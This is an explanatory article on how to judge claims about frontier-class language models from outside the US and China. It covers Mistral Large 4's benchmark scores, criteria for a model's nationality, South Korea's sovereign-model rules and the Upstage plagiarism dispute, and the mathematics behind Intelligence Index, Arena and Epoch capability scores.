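# Frontier-class language models outside the United States and China, and how to read rankings of models by country

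## What a frontier-class model is, and what a country ranking claims

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. People use these models for programming, research, office work and conversation. Almost all of the strongest ones come from American and Chinese companies, but developers in France, South Korea, Canada, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and several other countries build large models too. Companies, governments and journalists often describe the results as a place in a world ranking, saying that a country is "third in AI" or that a model is the best from outside the United States and China.

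On 6 October 2026, Mistral, a company based in Paris, released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4. Three days later, Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models and publishes the scores, had ranked Mistral Large 4 the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China.

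Large 4 scored well behind the leaders on the same tests. The ranking was based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several test results. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* reports that the preview scored 38.4 on version 4.3.2, against 52.7 for GPT-6 Astra from the American company OpenAI and 44.8 for GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests. In November, its *Mistral* page listed the preview at 25 on version 5.0.1 and the finished model at 26, while its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page listed the leader, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, at 65. So the October ranking could be correct and still mislead a reader about how strong the model is.

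### Basic terms

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters, runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and after each prediction adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct next token (a word or part of a word) more likely. Further training usually follows, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in all of this training.

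Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the network are split into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token, so most parameters are inactive at any given moment. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters in total. Each token passes through 4 of 128 experts plus a shared one, which leaves 49 billion parameters active, as Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. The total determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model, and the active number largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires. Mistral's previous flagship had 675 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active, according to Mistral (2025), so the total grew by more than half but the active part by only about a fifth. Neither count measures what a model can do.

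A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own hardware. Most of the top American models are closed and reachable only through their developers' servers, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. Open weights matter to governments that want sovereign AI, meaning AI that does not depend on a foreign supplier. Open weights alone do not make a model open source in the strict sense. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry lists the weights of that earlier Mistral model as public but has no information about its training data. Maier points out that any company that wants to sell Large 4 as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral.

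Many current models write out intermediate work before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. Large 4 rose only from 23 at medium effort to 26 at high. Comparing one model at full effort with another at medium effort therefore partly measures the difference in settings.

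A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FrontierCode 2.0, one of nine in the current Intelligence Index, contains 132 coding tasks taken from real software projects. The score reflects whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero. HLE-Diamond is more like an exam, with 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index as a whole is primarily a test of English text, and the firm measures other languages separately. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, but the index will mostly not reflect any benefit from that.

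### Where the frontier ends

The frontier means the strongest models publicly available at a given date. A frontier-class model is close enough to them, on a stated test and date, to compete for the same uses. There is no agreed threshold for how close it must be, and people who use the term rarely give one. In December 2025 Mistral wrote that its Large 3 had joined the ranks of "frontier instruction-fine-tuned open-source models", a category that excluded nearly every leading model of the time. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) used a numerical criterion, noting that four more companies had come "within single digits of #1". Most attempts to set a threshold use scores, time or compute.

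The usual way to compare scores is to express a model's score as a percentage of the leader's. Large 4's preview had 73% of GPT-6 Astra's score on version 4.3.2, and the finished model had 40% of Claude Fable 5.2's in November. This percentage is easy to calculate and useful to a buyer choosing between two models today, but 40% doesn't mean "two fifths as capable", because the index's zero point is a convention. One component of the index starts as a rating from head-to-head comparisons, and Artificial Analysis converts any rating of 500 or below to zero. Moving that floor would change every ratio without any model getting better or worse.

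A fixed gap in points avoids the problem with zero, but it still depends on the test. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. A rule requiring a single-digit gap would therefore have counted the best open-weight model as frontier-class on version 4.3 but not on version 5.

Time gives a more stable measure. A model's capability lag is the number of months between the date a leading model first reached a given score and the date this model reached it. Measuring the lag requires no zero point, but it does require a scale that stays the same over the years. Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which the firm plots by country on its *AI Trends* page, is meant to provide such a scale, as is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

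A lag measured in months should always be given with a date, because the same number of months can mean a larger gap in some periods than in others. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A developer who matched the best model of six months earlier would have been level with the world leader in September 2023, but would now be behind at least one newer leader and probably several.

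Training compute seems the most objective of these measures, and lawmakers like it because a developer can know the figure before running a single test. However, they have not agreed on a threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26. The measure also works badly for comparing countries. Mistral said it trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Maier gives 3,800), which makes between 5 and 6 million chip-hours. Converting that to operations requires knowing how much of the chips' capacity the training run used. Franzen (2026) notes in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that exact comparisons are difficult because competitors do not publish complete figures on a uniform basis.

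Developers also differ in how capable a model they can train with the same compute. According to Mistral, three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the finished Large 4 raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%. A compute figure for the main training run would be the same for both versions. Compute is probably best used to rule out models far too small to be at the frontier, and it is little help in ranking the rest.

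### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a country is third in AI, or has the best model outside the United States and China, may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the country has a lab able to build a large model. One model is enough to show this, provided the lab trained it from scratch, as Mistral says it did with Large 4 on European infrastructure. The model's scores don't affect the claim, since a lab able to build a large model can still build a mediocre one. The claim still has some weight, because a country with such a lab has people who know how to run a large training job and can run another.

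The best model outside the United States and China only has to beat models from other countries. This ranking excludes the two countries with the strongest models, so it does not measure how far a model is behind the strongest ones. A model could stay first for a year while falling further behind them every month.

Small changes in wording also change which models are being compared. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms" any open-weight models* (2026) reported that, in the week of the preview, Mistral said Large 4 was "significantly outperforming" any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* described the claim as being the best open-weight design outside China. Artificial Analysis's comparison covered both closed and open models but left out those from the US and China. Maier remarks that Mistral's version omits the strongest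 open models, which are Chinese. It also omits closed American models.

The strongest claim is that the country's model competes with the leaders' models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, came close to making this claim at the launch when he said that the model was above the Chinese ones "on certain aspects, including cyber", and that it was therefore untrue that Europe could not compete. His statement about cyber holds up fairly well. On Artificial Analysis's test of finding and fixing security flaws, the finished Large 4 scored 51%, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 36% and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 41%. Two other Chinese models did better, MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%.

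Large 4 arguably competes in particular fields. In Journal du Net's comparison, the preview scored 15.8% on a benchmark of legal work, against 5.4% for GPT-6 Astra, and led Astra by about a point on financial analysis. But it scored only 22.7% on the command-line test, against Astra's 59.6%. A customer with mostly legal work might sensibly choose the French model, and so might one that has to keep its data on its own machines.

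Price does not support the broader claim. The finished Large 4 costs $2.06 per index task at high effort and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54, but Claude Opus 5.5, another leading American model, costs only $0.98 at its lowest effort and scored 35 to Large 4's 26. The Opus score comes from version 5 of the index and the Large 4 score from the slightly revised 5.0.1, but a revision that small is unlikely to account for nine points. Large 4 does have downloadable weights, which Opus 5.5 lacks. On general ability, it competes with the lower tiers of the American companies' ranges, and "frontier-class" seems the wrong word for it on any of the dates and versions above.

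### The order of checks

Checking a claim like this in a sensible order saves effort, because a failure early on often makes the later questions pointless. For example, if a "national" model is a foreign model with some extra training, its exact score hardly matters.

1. Establish whose model it is: where the developer has its base, who controls it, and whether it trained the model from scratch or started from someone else's parameters.
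2. Find the test, the version, the date and the effort setting behind the score. A score without a version number cannot be compared with anything.
3. Look for the same model on other tests. A place that holds on one index and disappears on another is weak evidence about a country.
4. Make sure that the ranking is about the quality of models at all. Some rankings count how many models a country has produced, or add up its chips, money and researchers, and "third in AI" can come from one of those.
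5. List the rivals. A title such as "best outside the United States and China" depends on what Korean, Canadian, Emirati and other developers had released by that date, and it can lapse within weeks.
6. Measure the distance to the leaders, preferably in months and on a scale that has not changed in the meantime.
7. Ask what the position is supposed to prove. A model a long way behind the frontier may be all that a ministry needs to process its own documents, and may still make no difference to the race between the United States and China.

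## Deciding which country a model belongs to

Mistral Large 4 counts as French by almost any test, because its developer is based in Paris and the model was trained in Europe. Many other models have ties to two or three countries, so their nationality depends on what a reader counts: where the developer has its headquarters, who owns it, where the researchers work, where the training ran, who paid for the training, or whose model the developer started from.

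The right criterion depends on why someone is asking. A ministry that fears losing access to a model should look first at who owns and controls it, because an owner can withdraw the service. Someone who wants to know whether a country has people able to build the next model should look at where the researchers work and whether they trained the current one from scratch. Funding is a less useful criterion. A state that pays for computing power can attach conditions, as South Korea did, but the payment doesn't give anyone the skill to train a model.

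### What the databases record

Epoch AI's database of AI models has a field called "Country (of organization)", which lists the country or countries associated with the organisation that developed the model, or "Multinational" if the organisation has ties to several. Epoch has filled in this field for 3,640 of its 3,731 models, but the training hardware for only 1,199 and the base model (the existing model that a developer fine-tuned, or trained further) for only 709. An empty base-model field can mean either that the model was trained from scratch or that Epoch does not know which model it was based on. The database has no fields for the developer's owner, the place of training or the source of funding.

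Two widely read counts use Epoch's data but assign models to countries by different rules. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^23 operations and assigns each to the country where its authors' primary organisation is located. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) assigns a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so it can count the same model under two countries.

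If nine researchers in Toronto and one in Seoul publish a model together, the first rule assigns it to Canada, and Stanford's assigns it to both Canada and South Korea. For most countries, one co-author is enough to noticeably change the count. France, Canada and the United Kingdom each had a single notable model in Stanford's count for 2025.

### Owners, headquarters and chips

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, is the best-known hard case because for years an American company owned it while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, ran it from London. Its founders started the lab in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, and its headquarters were still in London in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A Bloomberg column published in ThePrint, *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), calls the sale a US takeover externally and a British one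 internally, because DeepMind went on to take control of the other AI work at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

That arrangement ended in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the daily running of the lab to become Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works in Mountain View, California, and reports directly to Google's chief executive. Oversight of Gemini moved to California with him (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said he had been handing over these duties for at least a year before the announcement. Hassabis remains at the London headquarters, but it is out of date to describe Gemini as "run from London".

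In its accounts for 2024, the British company DeepMind (2025) already described its business as providing research and development services to other companies in the Alphabet group.

Epoch AI records the Gemini models as American, which is correct in terms of who controls them but leaves out the British share of the work. Stanford's count seems to leave it out too, although its stated rule should include it. Google had 12 notable models in 2025, and if even a few of them had an author at DeepMind's London headquarters, Britain's total should be higher than one. Stanford's tally by organisation counts DeepMind's research under Google, and its tally by country probably does the same. Neither figure is much use for judging how much AI talent Britain has.

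After a cross-border merger, the same model can be credited to different countries depending on the counting rule. The Canadian developer Cohere signed an agreement in September 2026 to combine with Germany's Aleph Alpha, and plans joint headquarters in Toronto and Berlin once regulators approve. If researchers in both countries then publish a model, Stanford's rule would count it once for each country. Epoch could list both countries or enter "Multinational", in which case neither country's total would rise.

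Companies that train models in their own country rarely use domestic chips. South Korea's Upstage trained Solar Open 2 with 2 million hours of Nvidia B200 chip time, and Mistral also relies on Nvidia. By Stanford's figures, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. Classifying models by who designed their chips would make nearly all of them American, so the criterion is useless for a ranking. It matters more for sovereignty, because a country can keep running the model it has on chips it already owns but needs a foreign supplier's cooperation to train a much larger one.

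### Fine-tunes under another flag

In September 2025 the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Think, which is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) reported that the 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat much larger models in mathematics. They also stated that they had started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They chose it partly because its size allowed fast experiments, and partly because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so it allowed a clean test of their own methods.

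The Abu Dhabi team first trained the Qwen model on a public dataset of worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers. When a user asked a question, one outside model drafted a plan and another picked the best of three attempts. After the first training step alone, the model solved about 72% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. *K2-V2* (2025), a later paper on the institute's own models, gives 1.7% on the same exam for the larger Qwen2.5-72B. The two test set-ups may differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the exam skill came from the team's added training. The model's general knowledge and command of language came from Alibaba.

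K2 Think was good evidence that Abu Dhabi had people who could improve an existing model, but not that they could train a large one from scratch. All three counting rules above would still make the model Emirati, because every author on the paper gave the Emirati institute as their affiliation.

In January 2026 the institute released K2 Think V2, which starts from its own 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 model, trained from scratch, instead of one of Alibaba's. MBZUAI (2026) described it as fully sovereign. The case is fairly strong, since the institute says it opened the whole process from the pre-training data onwards. "Fully" is a slight stretch, because some of the science questions in the later training came from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset, according to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2*. Giving up Alibaba's model also meant a lower score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. K2-V2 reached 75.2% after the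 last of its intermediate training stages, against 86.1% for Qwen2.5-72B.

A derivative model is not necessarily foreign, either. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models, each built from a finished model in the Abu Dhabi institute's K2 Horizon series, with the same architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). The extra training raised average scores in Arabic by 9 to 35 points. Like the first K2 Think, Jais 3 is a fine-tune, but its parent model is Emirati.

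### How South Korea defined independence

South Korea had to settle these questions in public because its science ministry was giving computing power and data to teams building an "independent AI foundation model". Digital Today reports that the project notice required a domestic team to do everything from design to pre-training and excluded fine-tunes of overseas models. On the technical side, the ministry let teams use open-source components but required them to reset the weights and train them themselves. It also wanted teams to be free of outside control over their models' development and use, to disclose their references, and to respect licences.

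The first test of this definition came on 1 January 2026, two weeks before the ministry announced its first results. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, publicly accused Upstage, one of the five competing teams, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which help keep the values passing between layers in a stable range, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8% in certain sections. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 100% means they point the same way.

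Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied the next day at a briefing in Seoul. He argued that LayerNorm parameters look alike in most language models. Arithmetic supports his argument, because training normally starts these scaling numbers at 1. Two long, unrelated lists of numbers, each scattered around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.18, have a cosine similarity of about 97%. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, so for the same two lists it is close to zero. KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage had also compared the parameters using Pearson correlation and found no shared pattern. It also quotes Lim Sung-bin, a statistics professor at Korea University, who said that cosine similarity alone cannot establish plagiarism.

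Kim also made a weaker argument. Kim said the parameters in question made up about 0.0004% of the model, so the other 99.9996% was completely different, according to Digital Today. Ko had examined about 400,000 of the model's 100 billion parameters. Such a small sample is a good reason to doubt the accusation, but it isn't evidence that the rest are different.

The tokenizer was better evidence. Solar Open's vocabulary had 196,000 entries and the Chinese model's had about 150,000, but only about 80,000 entries were in both, or 41% of Solar Open's. Kim said models in the same family usually share over 70%. A developer can replace a tokenizer during fine-tuning, but that is extra work, and the Jais 3 team kept the tokenizer of its parent model.

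Ko's complaint about credit had more merit. Upstage had used parts of an open-source codebase in the software for running the model. The licence allowed this, but Upstage corrected the wording of its attribution after Ko complained.

The strongest evidence was the training record. Kim showed logs, saved intermediate versions of the model, and loss curves, which track its prediction error during training. The error began high and fell gradually, as it does when a model starts from random numbers. A fine-tune starts from a model that already predicts text well, so its error would have been low at the start. A company could in principle fake such logs, but the ministry's expert panel also examined training logs from all five teams.

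Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before cross-checking the analysis, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The ministry later cleared Upstage on both design and weights, treating the missing credits as an ethical shortcoming. The company finished second in the next round, in August.

Better tests for this kind of dispute now exist. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models using the large matrices that hold most of a model's parameters, leaving out LayerNorm. They took the square root of the sum of the squared entries in each matrix, which gave one value per layer for each type of matrix. For each type, they computed the Pearson correlation between the two models' sequences of values, then averaged the correlations across types.

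Their method distinguished among pairs of independently trained models, pairs of different sizes from one developer's series, and pairs that share a base. Three older methods also gave high scores to pairs with a shared base, so any of them would probably have detected a plain fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air. The older methods struggled to tell two sizes of one developer's model from two unrelated models.

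All of these methods need the weights. When only outputs are available, *TokenPrint* (2026) proposes asking each model 250 fixed knowledge questions and comparing the models' most likely output tokens. This can identify probable relatives, but it cannot prove descent, since independent developers often train on much of the same text.

The ministry announced its first results on 15 January and dropped two teams instead of the planned one. NC AI had scored too low. Naver Cloud, an arm of the internet company Naver, had placed among the top four, but the ministry removed it because of its encoders, the components that turn images or sound into numbers a language model can process. In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, explained that Naver's own technical report said its video and audio encoders used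 the weights of an existing open model unchanged. Ryu called external encoders a common choice in development, but Naver was removed because it had not trained them further.

Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the ministry had already finished its evaluation. Naver accepted the decision and said it would not reapply, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. In June it published a vision encoder it had built itself, described in NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

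The removal looks harsh if the rule was meant to test dependence. The encoders came without licence restrictions, so nobody could easily have taken them away, and the ministry's complaint did not concern the language model itself. The rule makes more sense as a test of skill, because Ryu wanted teams to do the training themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience". A pass-or-fail rule is probably too crude to measure skill, and the ministry promised more specific standards, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself. The first K2 Think would have failed the January standard outright because its whole language model began as Alibaba's, but K2 Think V2 would probably have passed.

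### A checklist for any model

1. Identify the developer and its owner on the date of release, and find out who directs the model's development and from where.
2. Look in the model card or technical report for "base model", "built on" or "fine-tuned from". If there is a parent, trace it back to a model that someone trained from scratch.
3. If the developer names no parent, compare the architecture, parameter count and tokenizer with those of well-known open-weight models. A close match in all three is a reason to investigate, and a single similarity score proves little.
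4. When a developer says "from scratch", ask for logs that begin with random weights and for saved intermediate versions.
5. Check the encoders and the training data separately, because a model can have home-trained language weights and borrowed parts.
6. Note where training ran, on whose chips and with whose money. These facts bear on dependence more than on skill.
7. If the country label comes from a database, look up its rule. One co-author may be enough.
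8. Write down the criterion along with the country. "Trained from scratch by a Korean company on American chips" is harder to misread than "Korean".

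## How rankings by test score are built

Most rankings of countries by model quality start with a score for each model and then take each country's best. Organizations calculate these scores differently, so a ten-point gap means something different on each scale. Artificial Analysis averages test results to get its Intelligence Index, the voting site Arena turns people's preferences into ratings, and Epoch AI fits a statistical model to many benchmarks.

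### A weighted average: the Intelligence Index

The October claim about Mistral Large 4 came from the Intelligence Index, the easiest of these scores to break down into its parts. Version 5 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The task counts and weights below come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the best scores are those Artificial Analysis published with version 5 on 27 October 2026.

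| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects that end in finished files | 91 | 15% | 1,812 (a rating) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating work across business software | 657 | 5% | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long PDF documents | 100 | 5% | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 132 | 15% | 46% |
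| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 66 | 10% | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research at the command line | 70 | 15% | 63% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions, with credit for not making things up | 3,000 | 15% | 48 (a combined score) |
| HLE-Diamond | Exam questions on reasoning and knowledge | 1,000 | 10% | 68% |

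A model's index score is the sum of its test results, each multiplied by that test's weight. Claude Opus 5.5, which led on 27 October with 58 points, scored 46% on FrontierCode, which has a weight of 15%, so that test added 6.90 points. Its 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science added 8.85, its 68% on HLE-Diamond added 6.80 and its 61% on CritPt added 6.10. These four tests carry half the total weight and contributed 28.65 points, and the other five contributed the remaining 29 or so.

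Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language model designs, calculated Mistral Large 4's category scores from figures on Artificial Analysis's site. On 2 November they were 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. A quarter of each is 10.15, 4.73, 3.25 and 7.93, and their sum is within a tenth of a point of the model's official score, 26. Raschka warns against rebuilding the total this way, because Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating in its official score while the published rating can keep changing.

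Science accounts for 11.7 of the 32 points by which Large 4 trailed Opus 5.5. Opus collected 14.95 points in that category and Large 4 only 3.25. Large 4 is also weak in coding, a category that is 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench. Mistral says the finished model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If Artificial Analysis measured about the same, Large 4 got only about 4% on FrontierCode. If Artificial Analysis's result was closer to the 27% that Downing reports for the preview, the FrontierCode score would be about 13%. Both FrontierCode estimates are far below Opus's 46%.

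The gap between the United States and China can be broken down the same way. The best Chinese model on 27 October was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46 points, 12 behind Opus. Nearly the whole gap comes from four tests. Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for 3.75 points (59% against 34%), HLE-Diamond for 3.1 (68% against 37%), CritPt for 1.6 (61% against 45%) and FrontierCode for at least 2.7. The FrontierCode figure is a minimum because Artificial Analysis counts Kimi as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and no open-weight model scored above 28% on that test. Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

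The weights are somebody's judgment about what matters, and other weights would be just as defensible. If knowledge work had half the weight and the other categories shared the rest equally, Large 4 would score about 31 instead of 26. (Other models' scores would move too, so this says nothing about its rank.)

Some of the scoring rules also matter more than their small print suggests:

- On GDP.pdf an answer earns credit only if it meets every requirement on the grader's list, which helps explain why the best model managed only 33%. A model that usually gets nine requirements out of ten right could still score close to zero.
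- AA-Omniscience gives 10% of the index for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating, which means not giving made-up answers. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would therefore collect 5 index points for never being wrong. That equals the entire score of Mistral Medium 3.5, a smaller model that Artificial Analysis lists at 5.
- AA-Briefcase is the component that starts as a rating from head-to-head comparisons. Raschka gives the full conversion: subtract 500, divide by 2,000, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. The best rating, 1,812, becomes 65.6%, or 9.84 index points. Another 100 rating points would add 0.75.

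A model's index score depends partly on which tasks the tests happen to include. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has 70 tasks, each worth about 0.2 index points. A model that solves around 60% of them could easily have scored six percentage points higher or lower on a different 70 tasks of the same kind, which would change its index score by almost a point. The same estimate for all the tests except AA-Briefcase gives a standard error of roughly 1.5 index points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because every model gets the same tasks. Still, Opus's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on 27 October is too small to mean much, whereas the 20-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Large 4 is far too large to be luck.

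Version 5 gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. Developers can't easily train on these tests, deliberately or by accident, so high scores on them are better evidence of ability than high scores on public tests.

### Votes between anonymous answers: Arena ratings

On Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two models without knowing which models they are, and votes for the better one. There is no answer key. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the votes to a rating for each model. In the form that chess players also use, the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

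$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%, or ten votes to one. The number 400 is a convention that only sets the size of a point.

A computer program finds the ratings that make the votes people cast as likely as possible. This works even for two models that were never compared directly. If A gets 64% of the votes against B, and B gets 64% against C, then A is rated 200 points above C and should get about 76% of the votes against it.

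According to Stanford HAI, the best American model in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, rated 1,464. When people compare the two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, the 39-point difference gives the American model an expected vote share of 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%.

Stanford HAI describes this gap as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage has no meaning. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction. It does change the percentage:

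| Added to every rating | Best American | Best Chinese | "Percentage gap" | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| 0 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| +1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |

All three rows fit the votes equally well. The starting number is a convention, like the zero of the Intelligence Index. The Stanford report puts the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in the text. Both percentages describe the same 49-point lead, divided by the higher rating in the first case and by the lower rating in the second.

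Percentages of ratings also make large gaps look small. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points, which Stanford HAI reports as 15.2%. By the formula, the leader would have won 73% of the votes. The share of votes is the better number to quote, and readers can calculate it from the ratings. Mistral's best model had a rating of 1,416 in March, so it would have won about 38% of votes against Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% against Dola-Seed. It would have won 61% against the American company Meta's best model, which was rated 1,335.

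Votes measure which answers people prefer, and those aren't always the correct ones. Voters often can't check a long calculation or run code before choosing. They also tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. Stanford HAI used the ratings with "style control", a statistical correction for that tendency.

A more serious worry is that companies able to test several variants of a model outside the public record gain an advantage, as Singh and colleagues argued in a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI. If a company tests ten equally good variants, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated one will on average look about 15 points better than it is. That is more than a third of the American lead over China in March, although the advantage should shrink as new votes come in for the released variant. Critics accused Meta in 2025 of entering specialised variants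 of its Llama 4 model, and Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed the accusations.

### One scale from many benchmarks: item response theory

Models from different periods are hard to compare using either averages or votes. An average requires every model to take the same tests, and tests stop distinguishing between models as scores approach full marks. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have few useful tests in common, because GPT-4 would score near zero on almost any test hard enough for the newer model.

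Examiners solved a similar problem long ago. To compare students who sat different exams, they estimate how hard each exam was at the same time as how good each student is. The name for this is item response theory. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses it with models in place of students and benchmarks in place of exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

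$C$ is the model's capability, which is the published index score. $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope $\alpha$ sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore separates models near its own difficulty very well, but is nearly useless for separating models far above or below it.

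The two formulas are closely related. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a rival model takes the place of the benchmark, and the rival's rating serves as the difficulty.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, explains how to find all these numbers. Three of its five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work and whose own models are among those scored. The researchers collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. They set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, and a program then adjusted these values until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. This works despite the missing scores, provided enough models share benchmarks to link the groups together.

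Epoch AI's current index uses a Bayesian version of the same method. It produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. Epoch AI reports the mean and a 90% interval.

Like Arena ratings, these scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves $C - D$, and so every prediction, unchanged. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes doesn't change the predictions. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 instead. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 165 doesn't mean a model is "10% better" than GPT-5.

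Differences between scores are easier to interpret than single scores. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a score of 161.3. That is 11.3 points above GPT-5, or a little more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, which measures a difference against the gap between two well-known models.

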